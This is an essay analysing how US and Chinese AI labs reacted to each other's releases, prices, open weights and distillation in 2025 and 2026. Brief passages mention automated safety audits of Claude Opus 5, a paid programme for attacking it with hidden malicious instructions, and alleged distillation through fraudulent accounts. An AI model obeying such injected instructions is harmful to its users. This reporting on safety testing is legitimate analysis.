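R1 probably had more effect on who could use o3-mini, and how, than on when it came out. On 17 January Altman said only that the model would be available in ChatGPT and through the API. Six days later he said that free users would get it too. This was three days after R1's release but before the fall in share prices. OpenAI (2025) noted at the launch that this was the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. The company may have planned free access all along, but it had a strong reason to offer it because DeepSeek was already giving away a comparable model.

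OpenAI also raised the planned allowance for Plus subscribers. On 26 January, Altman promised them 100 queries a day. Five days later, OpenAI launched with 150, three times their allowance with the older o1-mini. The market crash and Altman's promise of faster releases both came between those dates. The timing suggests that these events may have influenced the increase, though OpenAI may instead have found that it could serve more users than it had expected.

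The clearest reaction was OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning. R1 showed the steps it wrote before answering. OpenAI had hidden most of those steps in o1, partly because competitors could use them to train their own models. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI made the change on 6 February. His admission is believable because OpenAI was giving up some protection against copying and gained little by crediting a competitor. A general industry trend is a less likely explanation because R1 had made the feature a visible difference between the two products.

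### The launches after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set itself. According to *Moonshot's Red Queen*, in the newsletter mtslive, K3 had already been available "in stealth", without an official announcement, for two days before the launch. The release date is therefore 14 July if release means first use by outsiders.

Google DeepMind gives 21 July as the release date of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on capabilities and safety that accompanied Claude Opus 5, is dated 24 July. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* puts the launch on a Thursday and on 24 July, but the 24th was a Friday. The Google and Anthropic models came out five and eight days after K3's official launch, or seven and ten days after its stealth release. Both were available before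 anyone could download K3's weights.

Neither company could have built its model in that time. Google developed Gemini 3.6 Flash from its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind gives the new model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data end, as March 2026, at least 112 days before the release. Google compared the model with GPT-5.6 Luna, which had appeared only in July, so it had evidently updated its comparison that month. The comparison also included small or mid-priced models from Anthropic and xAI, but not K3. Five days may have been too few to add K3, or Google may not have regarded such a large model as a competitor to Flash.

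The same announcement covered two more models, the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a cybersecurity model (PPC Land, 2026). Preparing three models for one date takes planning, so Google is less likely to have put the launch together in the five days after K3.

Opus 5 has a later knowledge cutoff, May 2026, but Anthropic had tested it extensively by launch. Its own staff and selected outside users tried "snapshots", copies of the model saved at different stages of training. For the safety assessment, an AI investigator ran about 3,200 sessions looking for bad behaviour, and Claude models summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training and searched the summaries for problems. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. The system card runs to more than 190 pages. For *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, more than twenty early customers described using the model, including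 one who had spent a weekend managing software projects with it. Anthropic might have moved the launch within July, but it must have begun this work well before the 16th.

There were also signs of an approaching launch before K3 appeared. Around 8 July, users of the coding tool Cursor briefly saw an unannounced model called "Claude Honeycomb EAP" (EAP apparently stands for "early-access programme"). *Is Claude Opus 5 Coming?* (Jessie, 2026), first published on 15 July, describes screenshots in which the model passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. Opus 5 did the same when it launched, but so had Fable 5, so this doesn't prove that Honeycomb was Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (Valletta Software, 2026), which was online by 15 July, warned that companies sometimes test models with partners and never release them. Opus 5 did come out in the week the title asked about.

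Anthropic's usual release intervals also suggest a late July launch. CometAPI (2026), a company that resells access to models, counted gaps of 42 to 73 days between versions of Opus 4. The same gaps after Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, would put the next Opus model between 9 July and 9 August. Opus 5 arrived after 57 days, near the middle of that range. Counting other models too, Anthropic's last three releases before K3 (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) came 16.5 days apart on average. If launches occurred at random at that rate, there would be a 38% chance of one in any given eight days.

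None of this rules out Anthropic bringing the launch forward by a few days. It knew that K3's weights were due by 27 July and may have wanted to launch before then. On launch day, it was also still setting up a programme that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 with hidden malicious instructions. For earlier models, it had already run the programme and published the results in the system card. The unfinished work would fit a hurried launch, but companies often release products with something left to finish.

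K3 may not have put Anthropic under much pressure. In Taboga's comparison of prices from 15 to 17 July, futures tied to Anthropic's expected share listing fell by 1.8% and those tied to OpenAI's by 5.0%, while shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Investors seem to have seen K3 mainly as a threat to other Chinese labs. However, trading in the futures may have been too thin to give reliable prices, and a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected markets on those days. A commentator quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) took US chief executives' lobbying in Washington against open-weight models as a sign that their labs were "clearly worried". Worry would give a lab a motive to hurry, but the lobbying began before K3 and is weak evidence about launch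 dates.

### Whether US labs keep finished models in reserve

Some commentators suggest that US labs keep trained models ready and release them when a rival makes an advance. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, says the launches of July 2026 are consistent with this strategy but that "no public evidence confirms it". He still describes the launches as competitive responses, though the order of the dates can't establish that.

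US labs have finished models that the public can't use. Fortune (2026) reported in March on a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic said it had finished training a model called Claude Mythos. The company confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers, and said it was being "deliberate" about the release because the model was so capable. According to mtslive, Mythos had finished pre-training, the long first stage of training, in February, and Fable 5 was released in June. If Fable 5 was the public version of that work, at least 75 days passed between the end of training and general release. Anthropic attributed the wait to caution about the model's abilities, including in cybersecurity. Nobody has produced evidence that it was waiting for a competitor, though a company might prefer to cite caution whatever its real reason.

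A lab that held back a model it could already sell, in order to answer a rival later, would lose revenue and some of its lead. A month of waiting would use up about a third of the 95-day lead that the closed models had over K3.

Anthropic had a possible reason to delay Opus 5. The model came close to Fable 5 in ability at half the price, so it was likely to draw customers away from the more expensive product. Anthropic might have preferred to put off that loss until a competitor was about to take those customers anyway. But Opus 5's training data ran into May, and the launch came 54 to 84 days after the data ended. Anthropic had to finish training the model, test it and try it out with customers in that time, so it can't have held back a finished Opus 5 for long. The same gap was 112 to 142 days for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Google had more time in which it could have held back a finished model,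 although ordinary development could easily have filled it.

A steady flow of models would produce the same pattern even if labs held no finished models in reserve. Anthropic released four models in the 57 days from 28 May to 24 July. A lab that launches a model every two or three weeks will nearly always have another in its final tests when a rival acts. Confirming the stronger claim would require a document showing that a lab had approved a model for launch and then left the date open until a competitor moved.

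Time spent on testing also affects how far ahead the US labs appear to be. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, with little safety testing, and so looked closer to the US labs than it was. DeepSeek's R1 paper listed problems that the lab fixed only in a later version. Suppose a Chinese model comes out 95 days after an equally capable American one, but the American lab spent 75 days testing its model and the Chinese lab spent none. The Chinese lab would have finished its model 170 days after the American lab did, so the release dates would understate the gap by almost half.

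### What a lab can change within weeks

A lab has the most freedom over the date in the last few days before a launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) explains that a small group of customers gets a new model days before everyone else, and that their reports influence the version the company releases. Once those trials are under way, managers can decide to launch on Friday instead of the following Tuesday. OpenAI had a finished version of o3-mini 14 days before the launch, so it could have launched at most two weeks earlier, and only by skipping the whole release process.

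Access is easier to change than a model's release date, because much of it depends on settings in the lab's own software. OpenAI could raise the Plus allowance from the promised 100 queries a day to 150 without altering o3-mini. Anthropic made Opus 5 the default model on its Max subscription and chose which kinds of request to pass to an older model. A lab can also cut prices or show more of a model's reasoning within days. But computing capacity limits how much access a lab can offer, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3 for this reason.

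A lab can't train a new frontier model in a few weeks. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, it said it had begun pre-training Gemini 4, which was still months from public release. Even a smaller upgrade needs further training and then testing. If an American lab decided to train a different kind of model because of K3, that model would have appeared in the autumn of 2026 at the earliest, after several other competitors had released models that could have had the same influence.

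## Whether Chinese models make US models cheaper and more open

A lab can change a price overnight, so a price cut soon after a rival's launch is more plausible as a reaction than a new model is. But an American lab may also cut prices for reasons unrelated to China, such as a fall in its own costs or an earlier cut by another American lab.

### How open weights limit prices

If a closed model has no close substitute, its owner can charge whatever customers will pay. An open-weight model of similar ability gives those customers an alternative, and any company with enough chips can supply it. Suppose a host rents a server for $20 an hour that generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. That is 18 million tokens an hour, or $1.11 per million. If the host charges $3, a competitor can download the same weights, rent the same kind of server and charge $2. Hosts can keep undercutting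 each other until the price is close to $1.11 plus something for staff, idle time and profit. If the server is busy only half the time, the cost doubles to $2.22 per million tokens.

Taboga argues that once DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the cost of renting chips limited the price of using the model, whatever DeepSeek itself charged. This limit is weaker for a model as large as Kimi K3, because fewer companies can host it. A licence that makes big hosts pay the developer would also raise the limit.

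A closed competitor can charge the hosting cost of the open model plus whatever its customers will pay for better answers, faster service or a supplier they can hold to a contract. Customers also have to rebuild their tools and permissions when they switch. They seem to place a high value on these advantages and on avoiding the work of switching. Taboga cites a study of usage between May and September 2025 in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. But some customers switch when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

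None of this limits the price of work that only a closed model can do. So if Chinese open models are the reason US prices are falling, prices should fall most for small and mid-sized US models and least for the flagships.

### US prices after DeepSeek R1

R1 launched in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, the closest US reasoning model in Taboga's price comparison, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Even US general-purpose models cost several times as much as R1, with GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 and $15.

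OpenAI priced o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than the older o1-mini and almost exactly double R1's price. OpenAI had presented o3-mini as a cheaper model in December, before R1, but hadn't published a price, so outsiders can't tell whether R1 led OpenAI to lower it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at the same price as its predecessor, $3 for input and $15 for output.

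OpenAI made the sharpest US price cut of that year on 10 June, reducing o3 by 80%, from $10 and $40 to $2 and $8. The model was eight weeks old, and OpenAI said it had made the same model cheaper to serve. DeepSeek had released an improved R1 thirteen days earlier, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $1.25 and $10, was a more obvious threat to o3 because it was comparable in ability and many US businesses already bought from Google. In November Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, a third of the previous Opus price. The launch came 18 days after Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking but only six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

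Flagship prices then went up. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, roughly double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. Anthropic's Fable 5 followed in June at $10 and $50. A newer model may need fewer tokens for the same job, so the cost of a task probably rose by less than the token prices did. Still, US labs charged more for their best models even though Chinese labs were releasing increasingly strong models throughout this period.

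### OpenAI's cut of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but kept the price of the flagship, Sol, the same. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains to customers.

OpenAI had described those gains the day before in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). It said that Sol had rewritten the company's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips, and that this and other kernel improvements had reduced serving costs by 20%.

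A 20% saving in serving costs explains little of Luna's price cut. If OpenAI kept the same markup (the ratio of price to cost), a 20% fall in cost would lower the price by 20%, which is how much Terra's price fell. Luna's price fell by 80%. If its cost fell by 20%, its markup fell to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 of its previous level, a drop of 75%.

| GPT-5.6 model | Old price (input, output) | New price | Change in price | Change in markup if serving costs fell 20% |
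|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00, $6.00 | $0.20, $1.20 | −80% | −75% |
| Terra | $2.50, $15.00 | $2.00, $12.00 | −20% | none |
| Sol | $5.00, $30.00 | $5.00, $30.00 | none | +25% |

To make money on Luna at the new price with only a 20% saving, OpenAI must previously have charged more than four times what the model cost to serve. Suppose Luna had cost 25 cents per million input tokens to serve, a quarter of the old $1 price. The saving would reduce that cost to 20 cents, the same as the new price, leaving nothing to pay for training or staff.

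Alternatively, Luna may have become much cheaper to run. OpenAI reported two other improvements. One made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient, which would lower the cost of each output token by about 13%. If this came on top of the kernel saving, the total saving would be about 30%, and the markup would still have to fall by 71%. The other was better load balancing, which is how requests are shared among machines. OpenAI said this had "dramatically reduced" costs but gave no figure. For the markup to stay the same, load balancing and any other savings would have had to cut the remaining cost by 71% for Luna, but not for Terra or Sol. This is possible, since OpenAI gave no separate cost figures for Luna, but it seems more likely that the company accepted a much smaller markup.

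OpenAI might have cut Luna's price without any rival in mind. Luna suits bulk work such as sorting documents or customer messages, and companies may do far more of that when it is cheap. If usage rose fivefold, OpenAI's revenue from Luna would be unchanged. But according to the same engineering post, demand was growing faster than computing capacity, and a company short of capacity has less reason to seek five times the traffic. Competition would help explain why OpenAI cut the price anyway.

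At its launch price, Luna would have cost $0.79 for the coding job priced earlier, more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's $0.54. After the cut, it cost $0.16. *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (江, 2026) describes the chart of ability against cost that OpenAI used to advertise the change. On it, Luna scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $0.05 a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap but scored only about 44, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Luna but cost more. OpenAI evidently saw Chinese models as part of Luna's competition, though the chart also included Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

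### Whether Kimi K3 was the trigger

K3 was an odd model to start a price war. R1 had been a bargain, but Moonshot priced K3 at $3 and $15, well above the American model Grok 4.5 and three times Luna's launch price for input. Prices per token also flatter K3, because it writes a lot. It produced about 130 million output tokens on the tests that make up the Artificial Analysis index, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens alone cost about $1,950, or 80% of the bill for the whole run. Taboga collects the figures for K3 and its competitors:

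| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full index run | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29% cheaper to run than Sol but half as fast, and it was nearly four times as expensive as Grok 4.5. K3 threatened Sol, so if OpenAI had been responding to K3 on 30 July, it would probably have cut Sol's price. Instead, it left Sol's price unchanged and cut the price of Luna, which was already cheaper than K3.

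OpenAI was also thinking about lower prices well before K3. On 11 June, five weeks before the launch, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company was considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them too. The talks were at an early stage, and both companies were preparing to go public. Semafor was already writing about AI's "first price war" that month. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described its prices as the start of a US price war. Terra matched GPT-5.5 on tests of general ability at half the price.

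On 14 July, Altman wrote publicly that Sol was already half the price of Fable 5 and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). A quarter of Fable 5's price would be $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output, and Sol's output price was then more than twice that. K3 quietly became available to some users that day, but Altman was comparing OpenAI's prices with Anthropic's. Together, these reports make it likely that OpenAI would have cut some prices in the summer of 2026 without K3.

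K3 is a more plausible cause of OpenAI's next price cut. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported that on 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's price for three months, to $4 for input and $20 for output. These cuts of 20% and a third would lower the cost of the index run from $3,443 to between $2,295 and $2,754, a range that includes K3's $2,437. The three-month limit also suggests a response to competitors, because a lasting fall in costs would justify a lasting cut. But Anthropic's Opus 5, at $5 and $25, had been undercutting Sol on output since July, and the new price put Sol below Opus 5 as well. The timing and size of the cut are therefore consistent with a response to either K3 or Opus 5.

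### Cheap Chinese models and large bills

Other Chinese models put more pressure on US prices than K3 did. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash charged about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, and the two had close scores on complex coding tests. Even after Luna's 80% price cut, its output cost four times as much as V4 Flash's. Axios called V4 Flash DeepSeek's newest model on 1 August, so this version may have come too late to influence a decision announced on 30 July, but GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had been available for longer.

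Usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, show when customers began to move. Taboga estimates the weekly number of tokens that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four US labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
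| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The US labs' share hardly changed in the year after R1, then fell sharply over the next six months, when use of their closed models nearly tripled but use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. K3 had been officially out for only four days when the last week of the data began. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios that open-weight use had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The pressure was therefore building through the spring, which fits both OpenAI's discussions in June and its decision to cut the price of its cheapest model the most.

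OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market because it leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and companies that buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider, and it attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. Taboga's remaining 77% of tokens in July 2026 also includes open models from US labs and anything from companies outside the four, so not all of those tokens went to Chinese models. In August, though, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026).

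Counting tokens also gives cheap and wordy models too much weight relative to their revenue. If the US labs' 23% of tokens sold at the 2025 average for closed models, $1.86, and the rest sold at $0.23, the US labs would still collect 71% of the money. Prices had changed by 2026, so this estimate is rough, but it agrees with Liu's report that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in just seven of nearly 30 task categories. US labs were losing the cheap, high-volume work but keeping most of the revenue, which gave them good reason to cut the prices of their small models but not their flagships.

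Customers also had reasons to want lower prices that didn't depend on Chinese competition. 鞭牛士Bianews' *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, describes how employers had encouraged staff to use as much AI as they liked, then tried to control spending when the bills grew and the returns stayed unclear. That would have hurt OpenAI's sales even if no Chinese lab existed. But customers have more influence over prices when they can switch suppliers, so the effect of tighter budgets is hard to separate from the effect of cheap Chinese models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that rising bills led companies to look for cheaper models, and that many of those they found were Chinese.

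They could also find cheap American ones. Google released its low-priced Gemini models just over a week before OpenAI's cut, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. The cut made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and brought its input price to a fifth of Claude Haiku 4.5's, according to Willison (2026). Microsoft was promoting inexpensive models to investors in the same week. Google may also have been responding to China. It left K3 out of its published comparison table but said that Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less per task than K3 and other Chinese models, Bianews reports. If Google was responding to China, some of the pressure it put on OpenAI began there, and the causes of OpenAI's cut can't be neatly divided into foreign and domestic.

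### Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-6

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a lab changing its pricing plan, because outsiders, unusually, know what it had intended. It launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, which it planned to raise later. In August it cancelled the increase and made the introductory price permanent, so customers ended up paying less than they would have under the original plan.

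Liu attributes Anthropic's decision to Chinese competition, noting that GLM-5.2's output cost $4.40 per million tokens against Sonnet 5's $10. OpenAI's price cut for Terra, a mid-sized model like Sonnet 5, looks like the more direct cause. GLM-5.2's price was already well below Sonnet 5's planned price when Anthropic was willing to go ahead. OpenAI then cut Terra to $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. After that, raising Sonnet 5's input price at all, or its output price by more than $2, would have made it more expensive than Terra. K3 had also appeared by then, but it cost more than Sonnet 5. Chinese competition may have influenced Anthropic mostly indirectly, through whatever it contributed to OpenAI's price cut.

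Anthropic would probably have charged the same price for Opus 5 without K3. It charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, as it had for several versions, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic usually makes its products cheaper this way, by improving its models without raising the price. Reports of a price war often include Opus 5 because it came close to Fable 5 in performance at half the price, a large saving for customers who would otherwise have bought Fable 5.

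OpenAI cut prices again on 22 September, when it released two new models. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI credited better inference (the running of trained models) and caching, and a spokesperson confirmed that the prices were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Sol was by then a mid-priced model, because GPT-6 Astra had replaced it as the flagship. Luna's input price had fallen by 90% in under eleven weeks, and the new version was also better.

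OpenAI appears to have been looking at American rivals when it set its prices. GPT-6 Sol cost exactly the same as Sonnet 5, and GPT-6 Luna's input price matched Meta's, the lowest in Franzen's comparison. Meanwhile, some Chinese prices were rising. B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) reported in August that several Chinese companies were raising fees, and DeepSeek charged $0.60 for V4.1 Flash output even off-peak, more than double the $0.28 for V4 Flash. GPT-6 Luna was cheaper than V4.1 Flash. If OpenAI had only been following DeepSeek's prices, it would not have needed to cut again. It may have wanted to win back lost customers or keep up with Anthropic and Meta.

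### Prices that were already falling

The price of a given level of AI ability normally falls quickly, because chips improve and labs learn to get the same results from smaller models. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated the rate by finding the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. Depending on the test and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

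At Epoch AI's median rate, prices fall by about 14% in two weeks and 80% in five months. At its slowest rate, an 80% fall takes almost nine months. Luna's price fell by 80% three weeks after launch. However, the trend describes the cheapest model on the market, and a single lab changes its prices in steps, so a large cut after a period of high prices may only bring that lab back into line with the trend.

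OpenAI's own figures suggest that something like this happened. After the cut, the company said that Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of their cost per task, a drop of about 17-fold in a year. At Luna's old price, the figure would have been 30%, a drop of little more than threefold, which is slower than even the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Luna was expensive in July 2026 for what it could do, and OpenAI would have had to lower its price or replace it with something cheaper before long.

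This trend partly reflects China's influence, though, because DeepSeek and Alibaba supply some of the cheapest models at a given level and published Chinese techniques make American models cheaper to run. It therefore doesn't show how prices would have moved without China. It does rule out the claim that US prices would have stayed put without K3. In 2026, Chinese competition most likely brought forward cuts to small and mid-sized models by some months. The effect on flagships was smaller and came later, and the best candidate for an example is Sol's temporary discount.

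### Open weights as a response

Chinese labs also seem to have made OpenAI more willing to release model weights. In the Reddit session of 31 January 2025, a user asked Altman whether the company would do so. He replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the top priority.

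On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It said that open models would help organisations that couldn't afford closed ones or needed to run a model on their own machines, and that it wanted people to build on American technology. Later that month, Altman told reporters that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, according to CNBC. He said this wasn't the only reason for the decision, but that it had "loomed large".

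This evidence is stronger than most of what exists for prices. OpenAI had kept its language models closed for more than five years, and it changed course within seven months of R1. Altman's patriotic explanation flattered the company and was convenient, since the White House had just called for more American open models. OpenAI also had two years of evidence from Meta's Llama models that developers wanted downloadable weights. But Altman made his first comment before any such White House policy existed, and in it he effectively admitted that OpenAI had been wrong. OpenAI probably released gpt-oss sooner because of R1, and might not have released it at all otherwise.

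Not every American open model that came after R1 began as a response to Chinese competition. Taboga counts Google's Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the US responses to open-weight competition, but both families are older than R1. NVIDIA said it wanted to give developers the transparency and efficiency they need to build AI agents, and for some versions it also published the training data and methods. It sells the chips that most open models run on, so it gains when more companies run models themselves, whichever country the models come from. Chinese competition didn't give NVIDIA the idea of releasing open models, though it may have led the company to build larger Nemotron models or release them sooner.

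Taboga compares these releases with the way software companies adapted to free software after the 1990s. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, later supported it on its cloud service and charged for the computing. NVIDIA can take the same approach to open models because it earns its money from chips. OpenAI has more to lose because it sells access to models. It limited the risk by making gpt-oss small enough to run on modest hardware and keeping its best models closed. Anthropic, which has no chip or cloud business to benefit from free models, has responded to Chinese competition by making access to Claude cheaper, but has not released the weights.

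## How US releases shape Chinese ones

Chinese competition probably brought forward some American price cuts and helped persuade OpenAI to publish model weights. For this to be a cycle, American releases must also change what Chinese labs build or when they release it. The best early evidence of this comes from the four months after OpenAI released o1.

### Chinese reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model into its chatbot on 20 November, 69 days later, and Alibaba published QwQ, a small open-weight reasoning model, about a week after that. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model.

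Three labs are unlikely to have produced the same new type of model within 130 days by chance, but a common cause could explain it. Researchers everywhere already knew that models solve more problems when they write out their steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the training method it later used for R1. Google also released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, so Chinese labs weren't the only ones to follow o1 with similar models. DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model eventually even without o1, but o1 most likely affected how soon it did.

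An American release can help a follower by proving that something is possible, setting a score to match, or supplying answers to train on. DeepSeek's paper on R1 lets readers judge these effects separately.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts showing that accuracy rose as it used more computing power to train the model to reason, and as the model spent longer on each answer. OpenAI kept the method secret. DeepSeek's researchers opened their paper by crediting o1 as the first model to gain from longer reasoning, and treated how to achieve this as an open problem. Knowing that the approach worked, they could commit chips to it that they might otherwise have spread over several ideas.

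The DeepSeek-R1 paper compares R1 mainly with OpenAI's o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Such a target may affect when a lab releases a model, because the point at which it matches its rival is an obvious time to launch.

Copying answers from US models seems to have mattered least. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, and DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without examples of reasoning. It trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems, a program checked the final answers, and training favoured whatever had led to correct ones. R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI said soon after R1's launch that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but published no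 evidence. DeepSeek later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though its base model had read web pages that contained some AI-written text. Other groups soon got the same effect from reinforcement learning in smaller models, which makes DeepSeek's account more believable.

The paper does show how useful a teacher model's answers can be to a weaker model. DeepSeek used R1 to generate most of about 800,000 training examples and trained a mid-sized Qwen model on them. That model scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead. Training on R1's answers was cheaper and worked better, but the researchers thought that going beyond the teacher would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

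### How distillation works

A developer picks tasks it wants its model to do better, such as a certain kind of programming problem. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It filters out the bad ones, for instance by running the code, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

During training, the student reads a task and part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. For a task x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it minimises

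L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to n.

A token the student gave a 25% chance adds 1.39 to this sum, while one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11. Once the sum stops falling, the developer tests the student to find what it still does badly, then collects more tasks of that kind.

A lab that distils its own large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) can use both the teacher's text and the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't choose, which contain more information than the text alone. An outsider usually gets only the text, but can still use the teacher in other ways, such as to grade the student's attempts or create practice problems.

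For AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In an early case from November 2024, about two months after o1's release, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appealed to teams short of computing power because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

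Other projects in the review have little to do with recent releases. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, then 21 months old, to write plans for teams of AI agents. An old, cheap teacher model may be good enough for work like this, in which case a new American model makes no difference.

### Anthropic's allegations

Some Chinese labs seem to have pursued the newest US models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's output without permission.

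| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main purposes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is the fastest documented response by a Chinese lab to an American release, and it meets the definition of a reaction because MiniMax could not have queried the model before it was available. The response concerned training data, however, and Anthropic's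 account contains no evidence that MiniMax changed its own release date.

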